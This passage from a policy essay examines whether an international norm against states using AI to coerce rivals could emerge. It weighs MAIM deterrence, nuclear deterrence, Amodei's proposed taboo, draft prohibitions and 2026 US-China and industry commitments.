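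The proposal is for governments to manage the danger. States would tell each other which projects they considered threatening and how they would respond, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody bombs a centre that only runs consumer services. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. The arrangement is meant as a stopgap until states can verify what their rivals are building.

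#### Objections to MAIM

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that stopping it is self-defence. Their reply is reasonable if the project is such a bid. But telling a state to abandon a project already under way is compellence, a form of coercion, and the leading state would probably insist that it was doing ordinary research. Attacks on power plants would also conflict with the 2015 UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure.

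Rehman and colleagues also question whether the threat would deter anyone, since a state that gives in loses its AI project, which is roughly what it would lose if the sabotage succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still help, because a determined leading state would have to spend heavily on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

Timing is another difficulty. Hendrycks and Khoja propose sabotaging a project when its AI systems begin to develop their successors without human help. David Abecassis argues that this process could lead to superintelligence in days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give rivals months or years. Jason Ross Arnold worries that governments will misjudge a rival's progress because they can see so little of it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence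 carries this danger. That is true, but poor information is a bigger problem for a policy that depends on attacking at the right moment than for most other policies.

Critics also complain that MAIM has no clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja think vague threats can still deter. They point out that no state has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the US government has never said exactly how it would respond to one. Still, a nuclear explosion is much easier to recognise than the moment when AI research becomes dangerous enough to justify sabotage.

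In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps. He estimates about a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American lead to disempower it. If it does, he sees a 60 percent chance that it will sabotage American projects enough to delay them by six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Together these give a probability of about 25 percent. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, but they are a useful check on the claim that MAIM is the default, because the argument can fail at any step. For example, China might hope to catch up instead, or might fear American retaliation.

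Delaney also doubts promises of restraint, because he finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would bind it once it had a decisive advantage. He still recommends such commitments to people who would rather see the United States race ahead than face MAIM. These commitments have a drawback, since reassuring rivals could help an aggressive leader reach the position they fear.

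MAIM is meant to stop any state from gaining a decisive advantage, whereas restraint concerns what a state does if it gains one. A government could pursue both, and keeping chips abroad would partly combine them by leaving the leader open to sabotage. But restraint calls for a norm against coercion, which would govern how states use AI, while MAIM calls for one on what they may build. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more willing to treat the pursuit of superintelligence itself as a grave escalation.

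### How much nuclear arsenals already prevent

If AI cannot overcome nuclear deterrence, the leading state will face a limit on coercion even without a norm. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment make this case in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, arguing that nobody can safely threaten the territory or government of a state that can answer an attack with a devastating nuclear strike. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, but this gives the United States little power over matters that Russia considers vital.

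To remove that limit, the leader would have to destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or build a nearly perfect missile defence. Submarines are the hardest targets because seawater blocks radar and ocean noise easily hides the faint sounds they make. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors to find them, but the defender could use decoys that play recordings of submarines.

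A disarming strike that nearly succeeded would not be enough. Destroying 95 percent of a force of 400 warheads would leave 20, and Winter-Levy says that a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200. The attacker also could not rehearse against the real target. James Fearon, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), also stresses that such a strike would be complex and impossible to test.

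Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is less willing to rely on nuclear deterrence in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He suggests that powerful AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He admits that none of this may be feasible but considers the stakes too high to assume that it isn't. He also asks whether a democracy would use nuclear weapons to stop an invasion by drones. If an attacker thought it would not, even working weapons might fail to deter.

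Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept part of this. They think the networks that link leaders to their weapons are more vulnerable than deep bunkers or submarines. If AI improved faster than governments could adapt, a rival's arsenal might be exposed for a time. The rival might not know it, since better software for analysing satellite images leaves no visible trace. Their case against a reliable disarming strike is a judgement about technology that does not exist yet, but it is still the stronger one, because the attacker has to succeed against every part of an arsenal and the defender needs only a few warheads to survive.

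Rivals may also start a war out of a mistaken fear of such a strike. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists reassurance among the ways to prevent this, along with protecting AI facilities and threatening to retaliate.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, warn that frightened states might protect their arsenals by letting more officers order a launch, or by building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps stopping them. Either would make accidental nuclear war more likely. A believable promise of restraint could reduce the pressure to take such steps.

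Even a secure nuclear arsenal protects only interests that justify a nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib expect a state with a large lead in AI to win conventional wars against smaller countries, or through them as proxies, as long as it does not invade a nuclear power. They think that if China won the AI race, the United States could still defend its own territory but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

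Most countries have no nuclear weapons. They are the easiest to coerce and the least able to start a preventive war against the leader. Patell and Guest's appeal to self-interest is therefore weakest for the countries that most need protection. A leader that wanted only to avoid war could reassure China or Russia and continue to threaten smaller states. Those states would need a norm that the leader followed for reasons other than avoiding war.

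### Amodei's taboo against AI-enabled totalitarianism

Amodei's proposal is much closer to a nuclear taboo than any of these strategies. He wants democracies to limit their own governments first, then build on that example to establish "an international taboo against the worst abuses of powerful AI". In some cases, he would treat such abuses as crimes against humanity.

The passage names mass surveillance, mass propaganda and certain offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons. Amodei mainly discusses the first two as ways for a government to control its own people. He fears that AI could identify everyone who disagrees with the government, or persuade a population to accept repression. Current dictators need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse, but machines would remove this limit.

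The third abuse also covers some attacks on other countries. Earlier in the section, Amodei warns that a state could use its advantage in AI to gain power over others, and that a fight between them might resemble a war between humans and mice. He also thinks surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a foreign country without any obvious moment of attack. His taboo could reasonably extend to such a takeover, since he says its purpose is to prevent a permanent loss of freedom.

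But Amodei does not propose a rule against threats. State A could threaten to cut off state B's electricity unless B gave up a province, without committing any of the three abuses. If B gave in and kept its own government, A would have coerced it without making it totalitarian. Amodei's taboo would forbid some ways of conquering a rival and some of the worst things a state could do after coercing one, but it would not cover most AI coercion.

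Amodei's other proposals would permit some coercion and perhaps encourage it. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to lead in powerful AI so that they can defend themselves, contain autocracies and limit their abuses. He supports helping democratic intelligence services weaken autocracies from within. He also raises a stronger version of his view, that people cannot accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists.

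These positions are consistent if the aim is to prevent totalitarianism. Amodei is also wary of democracies, and ranks those that are competitive in AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party among the actors that worry him. But to Beijing, a coalition with overwhelming AI that rejected China's form of government would look very much like the threat that Patell and Guest want Washington to disclaim. Chinese officials might take little comfort from the fact that Amodei runs a company and not a government if they interpret his essay as China's military researchers interpreted AlphaGo.

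The two proposals protect different people. Patell and Guest want to reassure every rival government, including those that oppress their citizens, that the United States will not destroy it. Amodei wants to protect citizens from such governments, and a leading state could cite that purpose to justify coercing a repressive state. Anyone drafting a norm against AI coercion would have to decide whether to make an exception for ending repression abroad. An exception would give the leading state a ready excuse for coercion, but without one the norm would protect dictators as well as their neighbours.

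## What a taboo on AI coercion would need, and what exists so far

Even if governments agreed on whom an AI norm should protect, it would still need the conditions that helped earlier norms take hold. Some specialists doubt that nuclear weapons are a good guide to those conditions. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, grant that both technologies need scarce inputs, such as enriched uranium and advanced chips. But inspectors can tell peaceful nuclear work from military work, because a country can run power reactors without the steps that make bomb material, while no comparable line separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones. Private firms also dominate AI development. In 2023 they built 51 notable models, and governments built two. Once a developer releases a model openly, little can stop it from spreading.

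McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, is more sympathetic to the analogy and thinks a treaty could in theory stigmatise governments that seek an advantage from especially dangerous kinds of AI. But he warns that governments would struggle to agree on which dangers to address, because AI is easier to copy than a bomb and affects far more of society.

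Many of these objections are about possession. McNamara uses "nuclear taboo" to mean the shame of building a bomb outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas Tannenwald uses it to mean a taboo on using one. If AI is easy to copy, a ban on having it will probably fail, but a norm against coercion might do better because a rival that can copy the leader's models is harder to coerce. The lack of a line between peaceful and harmful systems is a problem for both kinds of norm.

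The table compares AI coercion with the older cases. The entries are rough judgements, and historians would dispute several of them.

| Condition | Nuclear use | Poison gas | Cyberattacks | Conquest | AI coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bright line | Yes | Mostly | No | Mostly | No |
| Violations that others can see and attribute | Yes | Usually, in time | Sometimes, slowly | Yes | Rarely |
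| A shared image of harm | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Advocates with public backing | Yes | At times | Few | Yes, between the wars | Only on related issues |
| Repeated, visible restraint | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not yet |
| Time to develop | Decades | Decades | Two decades of talks | Decades | Perhaps a few years |
| Third states willing to punish | Never tested | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Doubtful |
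| Targets able to retaliate | Often | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes | Mainly nuclear powers |

Four cases are too few to prove which conditions a norm needs. But the norm on cyberattacks is the weakest of these norms, and its violations are the hardest to trace.

### A line without a weapon

Unlike campaigners against the bomb, campaigners against AI coercion have no distinct object to point to, but many norms prohibit conduct rather than an object. Torturers have used water, electricity and lack of sleep, and people can condemn torture without stigmatising any of these. The norm against conquest also applies regardless of the weapon.

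Klyman and Piliero likewise recommend limiting what states do with AI instead of trying to contain the technology. One of their precedents is the 2015 promise by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property through hacking. Another is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres by American and Soviet warships but not the ships themselves. They also cite the Outer Space Treaty, which holds governments responsible for what their companies do in space. A similar rule would matter for AI because companies build most of it.

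The naval agreement survived the Cold War, but it had advantages that a norm against AI coercion would lack. Captains could see each other's ships, and neither navy gained anything from a collision. China's promise on hacking is a closer parallel, since China was giving up something useful. Chinese commercial hacking seems to have declined for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

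Drafters could also write a rule that doesn't mention AI and forbids any state to extract concessions by threatening another's survival. Nobody would then have to prove that AI had contributed to a threat. But the nuclear powers would accept such a rule only if it exempted deterrence, and Putin showed in 2022 how easily a government can present compellence as deterrence. A norm against AI coercion could perhaps become as clear as the norm against conquest, but probably not as clear as "no nuclear explosions".

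### Threats that outsiders never hear

Covert coercion is a harder problem, but a threat cannot work unless its target knows about it, so every act of coercion has at least one witness with a grievance. To give that witness a reason to speak, other states could promise in advance to help any government that reported a threat, and to refuse to recognise whatever it had signed under pressure. The law of treaties already provides for such a refusal where the threat was one of force. A government that feared immediate punishment might still stay quiet.

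People inside the leading state might also leak its plans, as some evidently did with the nuclear planning of 1968. To threaten a rival's power grid, a government needs hackers to get into the network, officials to draft the demand, and perhaps company engineers to run the models. AI systems could reduce the number of people who need to know. Requiring human involvement in such operations would have the side benefit of including people who can refuse orders or leak them.

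To counter implied threats, governments could agree to answer publicly when asked whether a demand is backed by the threat of an AI-enabled attack. The White House did something like this in April 2026, when it denied that Vance's remarks about Iran implied the use of nuclear weapons. A public denial would make the threat less useful, since the target could quote it when refusing, though the leading state could lie. If that state's superiority were obvious enough, a rival might give up a disputed island before anyone had mentioned it, and no rule about conduct could prevent this because the leading state would have done nothing.

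### Without an AI Hiroshima

Klyman and Piliero note that AI has not yet caused mass deaths, and that nuclear governance was a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They hope governments will act on AI without a similar catastrophe. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, think fear of a future disaster could be enough. They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that people can identify the evils they must avoid more easily than the goods they hope to achieve. One of their examples is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

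In 1995 states also outlawed lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had regularly used them, but armies could manage without these weapons. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, partly because it doubted their military value. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The convention gave nobody the power to inspect the programme. Fear can lead states to agree to a treaty in advance, but it's less likely to make them give up a decisive advantage.

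Current fears about AI also center on a lack of human control rather than on coercion. Kritski and Almeida worry mainly about machines that select targets without meaningful human control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects fatal AI mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", as he told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Such a disaster would create revulsion against uncontrolled machines, but not necessarily against a president who used well-controlled ones to intimidate a rival. It could even encourage coercion, because the leading state might cite the disaster when demanding that its rivals shut down their AI projects.

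History offers an image of coercion without a battle. In Berlin, in the early hours of 15 March 1939, the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, signed away what remained of his country's independence after Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague. German troops occupied Prague that morning almost without a fight. People who would be unmoved by the phrase "AI-enabled compellence" can understand what happened to Hácha, though they would probably feel less strongly about a hostile dictator in his position.

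People who might campaign against AI coercion are busy with related causes. Activists have worked against autonomous weapons for more than a decade. According to VOA, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November 2026 for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that American voters in both parties opposed unlimited growth of data centres in that month's midterm elections. Much of that opposition was about noise and pollution. Voters in the leading state would have less reason to protest against AI coercion than they had to protest against nuclear fallout, because the victims would be foreigners and the voters might benefit. A campaign would be more likely to start in countries that expect to be coerced, much as the non-aligned states pressed the nuclear powers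 in the 1960s.

### Practising restraint early

Even if a state needed to use a decisive strategic advantage only once, it could practise restraint beforehand, while its lead was still small. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States led China in AI by at least a year. If he is right, Washington could already decline to use that lead as a threat in every dispute with Beijing, and say so.

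McNamara recommends a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT, in which one power takes a modest step without being asked and keeps inviting the others to match it. Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed within two months. McNamara thinks the European Union is the most likely to take the first step on AI, since it is behind and would gain from a slower race. That makes sense for safety rules, but the first step against coercion has to come from a state with a lead, because the others have little to renounce.

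Early restraint by the leading state would be useful practice, but rivals would learn only a limited amount from it. While they can still retaliate, they can't tell whether the leading state is holding back on principle or out of caution. If it instead made small AI-backed threats that worked, and nobody objected, it would form a habit of coercion.

There may be little time for a habit to form. McNamara points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took about 25 years to negotiate and bring into force. Norms can develop faster. The campaign against land mines began in 1992 and led to a signed treaty in 1997, but it went ahead without the United States, Russia and China. That approach would not work for a norm aimed at the leading state.

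### Who could make the leader pay

Third states currently have some power over the AI leader. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. The Netherlands and its neighbours could publicly threaten to stop supplying any government that used AI to coerce another. They would risk an important industry and, in many cases, American military protection. The threat would also weaken as the leader learned to make its own chips.

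Patell and Guest's proposal to keep American chips abroad would give other countries more direct leverage, but the US government is moving in the opposite direction. Trump said at the White House on 20 November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country, KJZZ reports.

A target's own nuclear arsenal could be more dependable, and a norm could help keep that arsenal secure by ruling out attacks on its control systems. States without nuclear weapons would have to rely on allies and on other countries' disapproval, which did little to help the victims of Italian and Iraqi gas attacks.

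### Four possible prohibitions

A norm needs words that governments can repeat and apply. The table tests four versions of the wording against three threats by state A to state B: to disable B's power grid, to neutralise B's missile submarines and mobile launchers, and to use irresistible new weapons unless B accepts a government chosen by A.

| Proposed rule | Grid threat | Submarine threat | Demand for a new government | Clarity | How others would find out |
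|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI-enabled attack on another state's nuclear command systems | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Fairly high | Technical investigation |
| No AI-enabled attack, or threat of attack, on another state's nuclear weapons or command systems | Allowed | Forbidden | Depends on the threat | Moderate | Investigation, or the target speaks |
| No demand backed by a threat to cut off a country's power, water or hospitals | Forbidden | Allowed | Depends on the threat | Fairly high | The target speaks |
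| No use of AI to threaten another state's survival | Disputed | Disputed | Forbidden | Low | The target speaks |

The rule against attacking nuclear command systems would be the easiest to agree on. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) lists AI-assisted probing of these systems among a handful of dangers that the major powers all recognise. The rule's scope is unclear because some satellites and radars serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an army could blind a rival's nuclear warning system while aiming at something else. Intruders who only want to read messages may also look much like intruders who want to block them. Investigators who traced an intrusion might never learn whether a person or a model had written the code, so the rule would be stronger without the words "AI-enabled". Even then, it would permit all three of state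 A's threats.

Extending the rule to nuclear weapons themselves, and to threats, would cover the submarine case. But navies have tracked each other's submarines for decades and none would agree to stop, so State A would break the rule only if it attacked or said it might. If A had only become better at tracking, State B could hardly tell.

The rule on essential services would extend the UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure to cover threats of such damage. It deliberately leaves out AI, so no one would have to prove that AI was involved to show that the rule had been broken. The rule is clear because people know what a hospital or a waterworks is. It would also apply in wartime, so Trump's public threats against Iran's power plants in 2026 would have broken it, and his government would therefore be unlikely to accept it.

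The broadest wording comes closest to what rivals fear, but it is also the least clear. Governments tend to equate the state's survival with their own, so a dictator could call almost any demand for reform a threat to his country's survival. A state under attack would also insist on the right to threaten its attacker. Governments also disagree about who counts as a state. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China. After Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quoted Trump as saying that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". If the rule protected only states, China could coerce Taiwan and deny that the rule applied.

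GCSP argues that international cooperation on aviation, nuclear safety and disease began with narrow, practical measures and then grew. That favours starting with a narrow rule on nuclear command systems. Such a rule could have Tannenwald's permissive effect, because a government that obeyed it could feel free to threaten a rival's electricity. Pairing it with the rule on essential services would reduce this danger. The promise not to threaten a state's survival would work better as a statement of the other rules' purpose than as an enforceable rule.

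### What governments and companies have promised

None of the main AI commitments made by December 2026 forbids a state from coercing its rivals with AI. Most address the fear that people will lose control of machines.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi made a statement on human control of nuclear weapons. It covers only how each country makes its own launch decisions, so it leaves both free to use AI to find the other's missiles, break into its command systems or plan an ultimatum.

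Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years, in a forum where a single country can block agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations. António Guterres, the secretary-general, called for a ban on "killer robots" in the summer of 2026, but Kritski and Almeida noted in July that there was still no global control on such weapons. A treaty would make some forms of attack harder to prepare, but it would not stop a state from making threats with weapons that humans operate.

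The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 public figures launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. The acts it suggests prohibiting include launching nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. The last of these is similar to one method of coercion, but a ban on it would not cover a state that threatened a rival with a carefully controlled agent.

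#### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would talk about AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The first session took place that September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a standing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

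The channel could prevent an accidental war, for example if one side mistook a runaway system for an attack. However, the Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the White House had not explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose. Trump also did not want much openness. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News. A leader who thinks this way is unlikely to volunteer for the inspections that would make a promise of restraint believable.

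*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences. Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, and Chinese ministries objected.

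In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent then said on American television that the two presidents agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work.

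Trump also said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. When NBC asked him what the minimum safeguards would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. None of the four points in the declaration that the two men issued with Putin the same day mentions AI (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

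Of these steps, the understanding on human involvement is the closest to a rule about military AI. It would not restrain coercion, though, because an ultimatum ordered by a president is already a human decision.

#### The companies

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary. Its reported terms cover how companies manage their systems but do not limit what the US government may do with them.

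A few companies have refused some military work. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google chose not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. A year later, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost at once, which it said contained similar limits.

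Anthropic's refusal hurt the company, which makes it more convincing than a published principle. But neither of its exceptions would have covered a cyberattack on a foreign power grid that an officer had approved. To obstruct AI coercion, a company and its competitors would all have to refuse to help plan such an attack in support of a demand.
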